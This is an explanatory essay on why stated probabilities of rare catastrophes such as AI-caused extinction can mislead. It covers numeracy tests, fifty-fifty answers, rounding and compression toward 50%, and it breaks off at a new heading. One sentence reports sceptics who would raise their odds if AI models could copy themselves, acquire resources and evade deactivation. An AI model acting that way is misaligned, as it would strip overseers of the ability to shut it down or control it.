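# Numeracy, fifty-fifty answers and stated probabilities of rare catastrophes

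## From a belief to a stated number

A stated probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely an event is. Researchers have long collected such numbers about illness, death and everyday hazards, and more recently about catastrophes that have never happened, such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. The number is imperfect evidence of what the person believes, because it also depends on how well the person handles percentages and how the researcher asked the question.

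Numbers like these have recently moved from specialist forums into politics. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described lawmakers, investors and the public reacting to odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Readers have to decide how literally to take such figures.

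An exchange from 2023 shows why that is hard. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was interviewed on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, in the episode *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023). Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, retold the exchange from memory in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By his paraphrase, the interviewer asked Khan how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she replied that she had to be an optimist and would lean toward lower risk. Asked whether that meant zero, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

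Karger takes this as a sign that very smart people can misjudge low probabilities, and he then describes someone who is "not at all concerned" and still says 15%. He doesn't report Khan saying anything that strong. An optimist among people who say 30% or 50% could sincerely believe 15% and call it low. Still, 15% is only slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die, and few people would call that remote if their lives depended on it. We can't tell from the exchange alone whether Khan was more worried than she sounded or gave a higher number than she believed.

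Most forecasts become easier to check over time. A weather forecaster who gives a 15% chance of rain on each of a hundred days can count how many were wet. Nobody can do this for human extinction, which can happen at most once and would leave no one to check the forecasts. Until then, survival is compatible with a forecast of 0.001% and with one of 50%. Karger's approach is to test methods of questioning on events with known rates, such as death by lightning or by a falling refrigerator, and then use the best method for questions that have no answer yet. That seems sensible, but it assumes that a method that helps people estimate the risk from lightning also helps with an event that has no rate.

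### The steps between belief and answer

To turn a belief into an answer, a respondent has to form a sense of how likely the event is, express it as a number, round the number, and fit it to the questioner's scale. Separating these steps is useful because each introduces a different error, though people surely combine them, and some probably start from a number and work back.

Errors of belief arise while a person is forming a sense of how likely something is. The person may know little about AI or trust a bad source. Real disagreement also arises at this stage, because two well-informed people may weigh the same evidence differently, and rewording the question would not remove that disagreement. Some respondents form no sense of likelihood at all and say "fifty" to mean that they have no idea.

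Turning the sense into a number is a separate skill. A word like "remote" fixes no figure. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, let him test her on this with the chance that a given person in the United States will die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed lower than one in a million. He told her that death by lightning has a chance of roughly one in 300,000; she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and moved to one in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around one in 50,000. Rodriguez had known all along that stings seldom kill. What she lacked was a number for "seldom", and her first attempt was more than twenty times too low. (Karger added that one good result does not show that such comparisons help on average.)

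Rounding matters little in the middle of the scale but a lot near the bottom. Saying 65% when you think 63% is close enough, but someone who thinks 0.3% and answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which means the event is impossible, and 1%, which is more than three times what they believe.

The response scale also affects the number people state. On a ten-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, the point for 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the end, too close to mark with a pen. Asking people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" avoids that problem, and for human extinction it produces far smaller numbers than asking for a percentage. A conversation can supply a scale too. Khan's interviewer had offered her zero, and once she rejected it she needed another figure quickly. Fractions of a percent may not have come to mind.

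Small errors compound when people turn a belief into a percentage. A woman who thinks the chance of some disaster is one in 500, or 0.2%, might misplace the decimal point and get 2%. If 2% then seems too exact for so vague a matter, she may say 5%. Her answer is now 25 times the probability she believes, and anyone reading the survey would think she is much more worried than she is.

### Numeracy and how researchers test it

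Turning a belief into a number draws on numeracy. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, define statistical numeracy as an understanding of how to compute with probabilities, such as how to compare them or turn them into proportions. Researchers measure numeracy with short tests whose questions, unlike a question about extinction, have right answers.

*The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 1997) reports how 287 American women, mostly older military veterans who had finished high school, answered three numeracy questions. Asked how many heads to expect in 1,000 flips of a fair coin, 46% answered wrongly, and a third of the women expected fewer than 300. Another question asked what percentage of sweepstake tickets win a car if the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000. The answer is 0.1%, and 80%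 got it wrong. The researchers counted blanks as wrong, but the results were similar when they left out women who had skipped questions. Only 46% failed to convert 1% into 10 in 1,000, so the women had more trouble when the percentage was below one.

The sweepstake item requires the same conversion as stating a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe as a percentage. The women in this study had a different task, applying a figure for how much mammography lowers the risk of dying of breast cancer. About 6% of those who got no numeracy questions right applied it correctly, against 40% of those who got all three right. Numeracy therefore mattered a lot, but most women with a perfect score still did not apply the figure correctly.

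Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001), in *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples*, added questions about health risks and gave the longer test to 463 adults aged 40 and over. UBC Sauder's catalogue entry *Numeracy* gives two of the eleven items. In one, respondents pick the biggest risk of disease from 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. In the other, they write 20 out of 100 as a percentage. Cokely and colleagues report that about a fifth of this well-educated group failed questions on the size of risks, even though the items look easy. Results did not differ consistently between questions about medicine, money and gambling. That gives some reason to expect the same weakness in answers about AI, although nobody in these studies was asked about AI.

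Cokely and colleagues wrote the Berlin Numeracy Test for people who find such items easy. One of its four questions is about a town of 1,000 people. The town choir has 500 members, including 100 men, and 300 of the other 500 residents are men. The respondent has to find the probability that a randomly drawn man sings in the choir. The town has 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 25%. Respondents may mistakenly divide by the 500 choir members and answer 20%. Another question is about a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom is poisonous with a probability of 20%, and any other with a probability of 5%. The respondent has to find the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. Red poisonous mushrooms make up 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the total, and poisonous ones of other colours 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the answer is 50%.

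The older tests cannot separate highly educated people because nearly all of them get nearly every question right. Cokely and colleagues gave all three tests to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students. On average, they answered 82% of the Schwartz items correctly, 89% of the Lipkus items and 41% of the Berlin items. On the Lipkus test, the top quarter of the sample averaged 11 points and the next quarter 10, so one careless slip could move a person from one group to the other. Among doctors in training in the United Kingdom, 64% had a perfect Lipkus score. AI scientists' scores would probably bunch near the top too. If so, a researcher using the Lipkus test would find little or no link between their numeracy and the odds they state, even if one existed, because the scores would hardly vary.

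In the Berlin sample, the paper version of the harder test correlated at 0.34 with understanding of everyday risks, such as weather forecasts and claims about toothpaste, compared with 0.20 for each of the two older tests. Squaring these correlations shows that the tests account for about 12% and 4% of the variation between people, so even the harder test is a weak guide to what any one educated person will do with a probability. Scores can also differ greatly between online and student samples. Of 1,612 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 49% fell into the lowest of the test's four bands and 13% into the highest. *The numeric understanding measures* (2023) offers newer scales, some of which adapt to the respondent.

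### Missing knowledge and chance

Arithmetic is of limited help to a respondent who is unsure what the number should measure. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) uses the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Barack Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45. Bin Laden either was there or was not, so the doubt came entirely from missing knowledge, and better intelligence could have reduced it. This is epistemic uncertainty. Whether the raid would succeed also depended on how machines and people happened to perform that night, so the same plan, carried out several times, would sometimes work and sometimes fail. This is aleatory uncertainty, as in the roll of a die. The two often mix, as Fox and Ulkumen say they did in the raid.

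Even small children treat uncertainty from missing knowledge differently from uncertainty due to chance. In an experiment that Fox and Ulkumen review, children aged four to six had to catch a coloured block by placing trays under an orange door and a green one. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children covered both doors. After she had drawn it but kept it hidden, most covered only one, although they knew no more about its colour. Adults make a similar distinction when they state probabilities. In another study that Fox and Ulkumen cite, people claimed complete certainty about general-knowledge questions more than 15 times as often as about upcoming basketball games. In ordinary speech, people tend to say "I'm 90% sure" when they lack knowledge and "there's a 90% chance" when the outcome depends on luck.

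Someone who gives a 15% chance of human extinction could therefore be reporting how far they trust an argument, or trying to estimate something like a frequency. Nobody has a set of past civilisations that built advanced AI, so there is no frequency to look up and most of the uncertainty must be epistemic. This uncertainty can matter more than anything else when the probability is small. Suppose a forecaster's best model of the coming century gives a 0.1% chance of extinction, but she allows one chance in ten that the model is wrong and the true figure is 10%. Her overall probability should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from her doubt about the model. A high number for a rare catastrophe therefore doesn't prove bad arithmetic, since a very numerate person can arrive at one deliberately.

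### Ratios and percentage points

Her doubt raised the forecaster's answer by one percentage point, which would barely show on a chart running from 0% to 100%, but it also multiplied the answer by eleven. Similarly, moving from 0.1% to 1% adds less than a point but increases the probability by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Adding the same 0.9 points to 50% wouldn't change anyone's plans, but adding them to 0.1% might well do so. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 80 million. A government that weighs the cost of a precaution against the deaths it might prevent should be ready to pay about ten times as much in the second case.

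The same disagreements can rank in opposite orders depending on whether the gaps are measured by subtraction or division. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with experts and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). The table shows the figures for the years to 2100 that Karger gave to Rodriguez and Harris, with the gaps calculated both ways.

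| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Human extinction from AI, before debate | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 12 |
| Human extinction from AI, after debate | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |

The groups disagreed more about a mass catastrophe than about extinction from any cause when the gap is measured in points, but much more about extinction when it is measured by ratio. In the two rows on AI, the choice of measure also affects how much debate appears to have persuaded people. Debate halved the gap in points, but Karger, who rounds both ratios to about ten, says that anyone who cares only about ratios will see little convergence. The ratio did fall from 12 to 8, but on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten is an equal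 step, the gap shrank by only about a sixth.

A later project of the institute brought together 22 people, about 11 on each side of the question. The worried group put the probability at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That would be a tenfold increase, although it looks negligible next to 25%.

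Ratios also have limits. Dividing by an answer of 0% is impossible, and a tenfold increase from one in 100 million to one in ten million may not matter to any decision. Ratios are still a better guide than differences in percentage points when beliefs might be well below 1%. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often do not know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. Those answers differ by less than two percentage points, but the first is 6,000 times the second.

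## Fifty percent as a way of saying "I don't know"

A respondent who has no idea how likely an event is can still answer "fifty-fifty", and the survey will record 50%. That answer is correct for a coin toss, but if the true chance is one in a thousand, it is 500 times the true chance. A small share of such answers can raise the sample's average.

Answers of 0%, 50% and 100% are focal responses, which people give more often than the numbers next to them. The clusters at 0% and 100% are fairly easy to explain, because those answers stand for "impossible" and "certain" and people also round to them. A cluster at 50% is odd when the event is rare. The psychologists Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, started from several surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, in which the curve of answers had a "blip" at 50.

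They had adolescents think aloud while answering questions of this kind. One, asked for the probability of getting HIV from having sex, reasoned that it could happen or not, so it was "up in the air" and "a fifty-fifty chance". Another said "I don't know, fifty-fifty", then explained that a condom might always break. The first adolescent counted two outcomes and split the chance between them. The second knew one way infection could happen, but apparently not how often it does. Neither seems to have meant that half of such encounters lead to infection.

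Two studies then varied how people gave their answers. The blip appeared when respondents could supply any number from 0 to 100 without seeing a scale, and it vanished when they saw a scale with the possible answers on it. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin conclude that people answering the open-ended question think "fifty-fifty", a conversational phrase that expresses epistemic uncertainty, and write down 50. A visible scale gets them thinking in numbers before the phrase comes to mind.

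That does not mean the new answers are better. Someone with no idea may mark another point on the scale, such as 37%, which would be as meaningless as 50%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, acknowledge that the early samples were too small to settle this, which is one reason they ran a large Dutch experiment on response scales.

### Which questions draw more fifties, and from whom

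Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, studied what makes the blip at 50% larger. People said 50% more often when they judged the probability that one person would experience an event than when they judged what percentage of people would. This is likely because people asked about one smoker think that he will either get lung cancer or not, whereas people asked what percentage of smokers get it think of a group, and few would answer 50% unless they meant about half. Researchers can't easily reword a question about human extinction in this way unless they ask respondents to imagine a thousand worlds like ours.

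Respondents with low numeracy were especially likely to say 50%. This makes it harder to interpret surveys in which less numerate people give higher odds for a rare disaster. They may be misplacing decimal points, or more of them may be saying "fifty" because they don't know. Either would raise the group's average.

An experiment on intelligence reports supports the idea that expressing probabilities in words leads to more answers of 50%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, had 1,202 people read a made-up forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as a range such as 60% to 90%, or as both. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Those who had only the word were more prone to answer 50%, although an even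 chance is neither likely nor unlikely under the NATO scheme used in the experiment. All participants answered by moving a slider from 0 to 100, so a visible scale evidently doesn't remove the excess of 50% answers in every setting. However, they were interpreting someone else's forecast, and being unsure what "likely" means is different from being unsure whether a disaster will happen.

### Asking respondents what they meant

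The most direct way to find out whether "fifty" means "I don't know" is to ask. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 members of a Dutch internet panel for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, then asked whether that number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. They adapted the follow-up question from the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older adults. Two of its options describe the number as a relatively good estimate that the respondent either isn't quite sure of or doesn't like to think about. The other two are that the respondent has no idea and that no one can know the chances.

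Respondents said they meant "don't know" more often when they answered 50% than when they gave other probabilities. The survey asked about their own chances of survival, which most adults know something about. On less familiar subjects, the share of 50% answers that mean "don't know" could well be larger, although this survey can't show that.

The researchers also checked whether answers that respondents had explained as "don't know" were less informative. If answers are informative, older and sicker people should on average state a higher chance of dying. Among the "don't know" answers, the stated probabilities correlated less strongly with age, diseases and visits to medical specialists. People who say they have no idea may still know a little, because a weaker correlation need not be zero.

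Less numerate and less educated respondents to the survey answered "50%" more often, which the statistical analysis traced to their being more likely to say they didn't know. This suggests that they have trouble judging how likely something is, rather than expressing that judgment as a percentage. These two problems may be hard to separate, though, because someone who finds percentages difficult might say "I don't know" for that reason.

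Treating "no idea" and "no one can know" as the same answer is a problem for subjects such as AI. A person with no idea has no estimate to report, but a person who thinks no one can know may have read a great deal, concluded that the evidence can't settle the matter, and could still have a considered number to offer. Combining the two answers loses little information when people are asked about their own survival over ten years, because life tables exist. It would lose more in a survey of researchers about an unprecedented event.

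### Adolescents' stated chance of dying

The best-documented case of "50 percent" answers inflating the stated probability of a rare event comes from the 1997 National Longitudinal Study of Youth, a survey that followed young Americans over time. The economist Charles Manski wanted it to ask for percentages. The survey's directors thought young people could not answer such questions and wanted to use phrases like "very likely" instead. Manski worked with psychologists, including Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, who revised the wording in repeated think-aloud interviews until adolescents understood it.

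The final instructions should have discouraged answers of 50 percent, because they gave 46 and 52 percent as examples for a chance that seemed pretty even, and 3 and 15 percent for unlikely events. Interviewers then gave the respondents, about 3,500 people aged 15 and 16, two practice questions about catching the flu and eating pizza in the next year. Fischhoff and colleagues published analyses of the respondents' answers in 2000 and 2010, and *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations* (Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2017) compares the average answers with what later happened.

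| Event | Mean stated probability | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a high school diploma by age 20 | 94.5% | 92.0% |
| Be arrested in the next year | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Serve time in jail or prison by age 20 | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Become pregnant within a year (girls) | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| Die in the next year | 18.7% | 0.1% |
| Die by age 20 | 20.3% | 0.5% |

The teenagers' average estimate of their chance of dying was about 187 times the actual rate for the next year and about 40 times the actual rate for death by age 20. Their estimates for getting a diploma and being arrested were close to the actual rates, and girls put their chance of pregnancy at less than half the actual rate. General pessimism therefore can't explain the answers about death. An unwillingness to use low numbers can't explain them either, since the average answer for going to jail was 5.4%.

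The answers to both questions about death had a large blip at 50. The means were about 20%, while the medians were only about 10%. The median is the middle answer, so unlike the mean, it isn't affected by how far above it the fifties lie. We would expect this gap if a minority said "fifty" about something most people thought unlikely.

The answers also changed very little with the length of time, as you would expect if "fifty-fifty" meant "who knows?", which fits any period equally well. A teenager with an 18.7% chance of dying every year would have about a 56% chance of dying within four years, roughly the time left until they turned 20. The average answer for that longer period was only 1.6 points higher than for one year. Among those who gave different numbers for the two periods, a third gave the lower number for the longer one, which is impossible if the numbers are probabilities.

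Still, the mean and median are enough to show that fifties can't account for the whole error. With a mean of 20% and a median of 10%, at least half of the teenagers must have said 10% or more. The share of fifties would be largest if the lower half all said 0% and everyone else said exactly 10% or exactly 50%. A mean of 20% would then require 37.5% of the sample to say 50% and 12.5% to say 10%. Without the fifties, including any meant literally, the remaining answers would still average 2%, about twenty times the death rate for the next year. Any other distribution with the same mean and median would leave a higher average.

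The cause of the rest is less clear. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff mention that imperfect knowledge pulls judgments toward the middle of the scale. This raises estimates of rare events even if nobody answers 50%, partly because a person whose estimate should be close to zero can err only upward. Fear may also have contributed. Teenagers who stated a higher chance of dying also reported more concern about their health and safety and more risky behaviour, and the link with risky behaviour persisted into young adulthood. Their answers did not predict who died, but the sample included only a handful of deaths, so any relationship was unlikely to be detected.

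Adults in the Health and Retirement Study did much better when they estimated their chances of living to 75 or 85, with averages close to the life tables. Part of the difference may be that survival to those ages is neither rare nor certain, so an answer of 50% that means "I don't know" distorts the average far less. Because these probabilities weren't small, the comparison can't show that adults are better at judging small ones.

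Critics of probability questions cited the teenagers' answers about death as evidence against the whole method, and the survey dropped its module on expectations for several rounds, then brought it back without the two mortality questions. Dropping the whole module was probably an overreaction, because the other answers predicted school, arrests and pregnancy well. But the mortality questions, which failed, are the relevant ones for anyone interested in rare catastrophes.

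### Estimating the excess and redistributing it

Some people who say 50% mean it, so a researcher can't treat every fifty as noise. Excess fifties are the 50% answers beyond the number expected from the rest of the distribution. In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) devised two procedures for surveys that had already used open-ended questions. Each estimates how many fifties there would have been if respondents had seen a numeric scale, treats the others as excess, and redistributes the excess over other values. The researchers checked the procedures on their own data and then applied them to expert judgments about groundwater pollution and bioremediation (using living organisms to clean up pollution), so they evidently thought that experts might give excess fifties too.

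Redistributing the excess "fifty" answers requires an assumption about what people would otherwise have answered. Comparisons of the two formats on the same questions suggest that people who say "fifty" without meaning a number will choose almost any value from 0 to 100 when shown a linear scale. If so, it is reasonable to spread the excess evenly over that range.

To see how much this choice matters, suppose 1,000 people state the chance of some disaster. Eight hundred give answers that average 5%, and the other 200 say 50%. Sixty of the 50% answers fit the curve of the other answers, so the remaining 140 are excess.

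| Treatment of the 140 excess fifties | Mean of the sample |
|---|---|
| Keep them as they are | 14% |
| Drop them | 8.1% |
| Spread them evenly from 0% to 100% | 14% |
| Replace each with 5% | 7.7% |

The raw mean is (800 × 5 + 200 × 50) / 1,000, or 14%. Removing the 140 excess fifties lowers it to (800 × 5 + 60 × 50) / 860, or 8.1%. The most careful-looking correction, spreading those 140 answers evenly between 0 and 100, leaves the mean at 14% because they still average 50.

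It does change other results. In the raw data, 20% of the sample say that the disaster is at least as likely as not. After even spreading, about half of the 140 fall below 50%, and the figure drops to around 13%, so a newspaper reporting how many people expect the disaster would have a different headline. The median barely moves, because most people gave low answers and it falls among those answers under every treatment.

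Dropping the excess fifties means assuming that people without an opinion would, if they formed one, hold the same range of opinions as everybody else. Replacing them with 5% means assuming that these people would side with the larger group. Spreading them evenly estimates what these people would have marked on another scale, not what they would come to believe, and if they have no belief to report, those marks are no more informative than the fifties were. A researcher who wants to know what people with a view think should probably drop the excess and report how many answers that removed. The remaining sample is then no longer representative, because less numerate and less educated people are more likely to say fifty.

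These procedures correct the distribution for a group, but none of them can identify which 140 of the 200 people had no idea. Researchers who want to relate people's stated odds to their age or politics need to know what each person meant, so they have to ask, as the 2012 Dutch survey did.

### Rounding and vague beliefs

Fifty is also a round number, so a heap of answers at 50 could come from people who believe 47% or 54% and round. Despite the instructions, respondents in the youth survey rarely gave unrounded figures such as 46% except near the ends of the scale. Some of the evidence from response scales also fits this reading. A person who would say "fifty" to an interviewer may click on 48 or 53 on a line, which lowers the number of exact fifties even though people mean the same thing.

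However, rounding doesn't explain fifties for rare events well. Someone who thinks the chance of dying is 0.1% should say 0% whether they round to the nearest ten or use only 0%, 50% and 100%. Even on that three-answer scale, a respondent has to start from a belief of at least 25% to round to 50%. Rounding could therefore explain many fifties about the stock market, but hardly any about a healthy sixteen-year-old dying within a year. It also doesn't explain why the adolescents in the interviews said they didn't know.

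In 2010, Manski and Francesca Molinari developed a way to estimate how coarsely each person rounds. As *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) describes it, they looked at a respondent's answers to a group of questions on the same topic. If at least one answer was a multiple of ten such as 20%, they assumed the person rounded no more coarsely than to the nearest ten, so a 50% from the same person meant something between 45% and 55%. An answer such as 85% narrowed the range to five points. This method is more cautious than treating each answer as exact, but it assumes that someone with a fairly definite view on one question has fairly definite views on the others. A respondent could easily know a lot about her own job and nothing about the economy.

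Other people have beliefs too vague for any single number. In interviews about inflation that Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff describe, respondents often volunteered a range such as 1% to 2%. If a person's belief covers the range from 20% to 80%, 50% is a sensible summary. If it covers 0% to 100%, 50% is still the midpoint, but the researcher learns nothing from it. Manski and Molinari proposed asking for ranges directly, which would distinguish these two people from each other and from someone who means exactly 50%. The proposal seems well suited to rare catastrophes, where someone may be confident that the chance is under 5% but unable to say how far under.

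### How many fifties carry information

Gouret tested individual answers without asking people what they meant, using three rounds of the American Survey of Economic Expectations from July 1999 to March 2001. Respondents imagined putting $1,000 into a diversified mutual fund and gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later. They then gave the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts.

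For example, a respondent who said that the fund's lowest value was $600 and its highest $1,100 then gave the chance that it would be worth more than $500. That chance should be close to 100%, so an answer of 50% would contradict the range. Gouret measured the size of such contradictions and called an answer uninformative when the contradiction was too large. He made only weak assumptions about the shape of people's beliefs, and he did not classify an answer when those assumptions were not enough to judge it.

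By this test, at least 65% of the fifties conveyed no information. The rest, at most 35%, are not all meaningful, since they include answers that the method couldn't classify. Deleting every fifty would probably discard some real beliefs, but taking every fifty at face value would be worse.

Fifties also made up no more than 70% of the answers that Gouret identified as uninformative. The others were mainly multiples of ten or five, which researchers tend to accept as rounded opinions, so someone with no idea may say 20% or 80% without being noticed. In 2008 the Health and Retirement Study began to ask people who gave 50% for a rise in the stock market whether they thought the two outcomes equally likely or were just unsure. Users of the data then excluded those who were unsure. Gouret's result suggests that this removes most of the uninformative answers but misses many, so surveys should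 ask everyone the follow-up question.

His evidence concerns a mutual fund, for which 50% is often a plausible figure. For a rare disaster, a larger share of the 50% answers might well mean "I don't know", because fewer people can sincerely believe in a 50% chance of something that almost never happens.

Some evidence also seems to contradict the link between fifties and missing knowledge. In one study in *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, 206 people recruited online each answered six questions from a set on twelve topics and rated how far each answer was knowable or a matter of chance. The topics they rated as most subject to chance drew by far the most fifties, with 49% of answers on football, 41% on baseball and 37% on soccer. Questions about oceans and populations, which they saw as matters of knowledge, drew 4% and 5%. If people used "fifty" only for missing knowledge,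 one would expect the opposite.

Other studies in the same work suggest a way to reconcile the two findings. In one, 36 basketball fans gave 50% for 18% of questions about upcoming playoff games and for 20% of questions about the size of American states, even though they rated the games as much more subject to chance. In another, researchers prompted some people to think of uncertainty as chance and others as missing knowledge, and the shares of 50% answers were 23% and 21%. So the type of uncertainty may matter less than whether the respondent knows anything about the two sides. Many of the people who said 50% about football had perhaps never heard of one of the teams. The comparison is loose, since the fans faced different questions, and the prompts barely changed how people rated the uncertainty.

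For a match between two unknown teams, 50% is also the right answer, because we know nothing that favours either one. An adolescent who gives himself a fifty-fifty chance of dying within a year is treating death and survival the same way, although almost everyone he knew a year ago is still alive.

The same reasoning gives inconsistent answers about human extinction. Someone who knows nothing and divides the future into extinction and survival will say 50%. If the researcher offers extinction from AI, extinction from something else and survival, the same person should give each a third, which raises the chance of extinction to two thirds without any new information. A 50% answer about AI is still harder to dismiss than a teenager's 50% answer about dying, because there is no death rate to compare it with. Some people have followed the arguments and believe the odds are about even, but in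 an open-ended survey their answers look the same as those of people who have no idea.

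## How low numeracy raises the stated chance of rare events

People who answer "fifty" because they have no idea create a visible heap in the data. It is harder to spot people who think an event very unlikely but state a much higher number because they find percentages difficult. They may make mistakes when converting a chance from one format to another. They may make random errors, which near zero can only push an answer up. Or they may keep all their answers too close to 50%, which is called compression. These errors can occur together, but they have different effects on the median, on high probabilities and on the answers people give when asked again.

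### Failed conversion between formats

Even people who discuss risks for a living have trouble with very small ones. *Talking about risk in the context of genomic tests (TARGET)* (Fallowfield, Solis-Trapala and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops for 65 British breast cancer specialists: 32 oncologists, 24 surgeons and nine nurses. When asked how many of 1,000 people would react to a drug if the chance of a reaction was 1%, 97% correctly said ten. But only 58% could work out that a 0.0005 chance of a viral infection meant five of 10,000 exposed people might get it. Most of the specialists (83%) correctly converted 1 in 1,000 to 0.1%, which 80% of the women in the mammography study had failed to do.

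The 1% question uses a percentage and the 0.0005 question uses a decimal, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the size of the chance. In practice, the difficulties of small chances and decimals often occur together, because people seldom need four decimal places unless the chance is tiny.

Mistakes in converting a chance to a percentage can make an answer too high or too low. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 may write 1%, which is ten times too high. Someone else may work out the correct decimal, 0.001, but enter it in a box that expects a percentage, giving an answer 100 times too low. It is therefore not obvious why these mistakes should raise a group's answers.

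Conversion errors raise the average because an upward error adds more than a downward error of the same ratio subtracts. Suppose two people both believe 0.1%, and one writes 1% while the other writes 0.01%. Each is wrong by a factor of ten, but the mean of their answers is 0.505%, about five times what they believe. In a large group where most people convert correctly and the errors are evenly split, the median would stay at 0.1%. A form that accepts only whole percentages makes this worse, because the only possible downward error is to write 0%.

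Using words instead of numbers would not have helped the specialists. When asked how many people out of 100 would get a side effect described as "very rare", they gave answers from 0.01 to 10, a thousandfold range. Some presumably use the phrase differently from others, which is not an error, but a patient who hears it from two doctors could come away with very different ideas of the risk.

### Random error near zero

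Errors can also raise the average answer when nobody has to convert a number. Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 0.1% chance, and each misjudges the number by five percentage points, half of them upward and half downward. Five say 5.1%. The other five would say −4.9%, but surveys don't accept negative answers, so they say 0%. The average is 2.55%, about 25 times what they all believe. If they believed 50% instead, their answers would be 45% and 55%, and the errors would cancel out. If they believed 99.9%, the errors would pull the average down, because no answer can exceed 100%.

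A few careless respondents have the same effect. If 95% of a sample say 0.1% and the other 5% click at random on a scale from 0 to 100, the careless answers average 50 and raise the sample's mean to 2.6%, even though nobody is biased toward high numbers.

The median of the careless sample stays at 0.1%, so a researcher who reports medians would hardly notice the problem. Asking the question twice is another check, because people who err at random will tend to change their answer, while those who habitually stay near the middle of the scale should give roughly the same one. Low numeracy could plausibly make random errors larger, but so could haste or boredom. A bored respondent would probably also do badly on the numeracy test, which would link numeracy to stated risk for reasons that have little to do with skill.

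### Compression toward 50%

Compression affects the whole scale, with people stating small probabilities too high and large ones too low. In *Dissecting Bayes*, participants looked at samples of five or 30 points and estimated the probability of marked intervals. They systematically overestimated it for small and medium intervals. That paper and *Probabilistic Inference* both use a formula from Zhang and Maloney for such distortions. Applied to stated beliefs, it is:

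logit(stated) = g × logit(belief) + (1 − g) × logit(anchor)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. It has no floor, and going from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by about as much as going from 0.1% to 0.01%. "Belief" is the probability the person has in mind, and "stated" is the number they give. The anchor is the value their answers shift toward, and a person whose belief equals the anchor states it unchanged. The weight g is the share of the distance between belief and anchor, in logits, that remains in the answer. At g = 1 there is no compression, and at g = 0 the person gives the anchor whatever they believe.

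Suppose a man thinks a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance, and his anchor is 50%. The logit of 50% is zero, so the second term is zero. The logit of his belief is −9.21. If g is 0.6, the logit of his answer is −5.53, which corresponds to about 0.4%, or about 40 times the chance he believes. The table applies the same calculation to other beliefs.

| Belief | Stated at g = 0.8 | Stated at g = 0.6 | Stated at g = 0.4 |
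|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.06% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 79% | 71% |

At g = 0.4, a believed chance of 10% roughly triples, while one of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 245 times as large, though it rises by only 2.4 percentage points. The bottom row shows that the same error lowers high estimates, so compression is different from pessimism. If less numerate people compress more, they should give higher odds of a rare disaster and lower odds of something nearly certain, such as the post arriving this month. Compression alone can't explain why a group would give higher odds of both.

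A researcher who doesn't know g can't recover a person's belief from their answer. In the table, a woman who believes 1% with g at 0.8 and a man who believes one in 10,000 with g at 0.4 both say 2.5%. They would appear to agree in a survey, although their beliefs differ by a factor of 100. Conversely, two people who both believe one in 10,000 may say 0.06% and 2.5%, and appear to disagree by a factor of 40.

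The anchor need not be 50%. With an anchor of 10%, the man with g at 0.6 would state about 0.17%, which is less inflated but still 17 times his belief.

### Cognitive uncertainty

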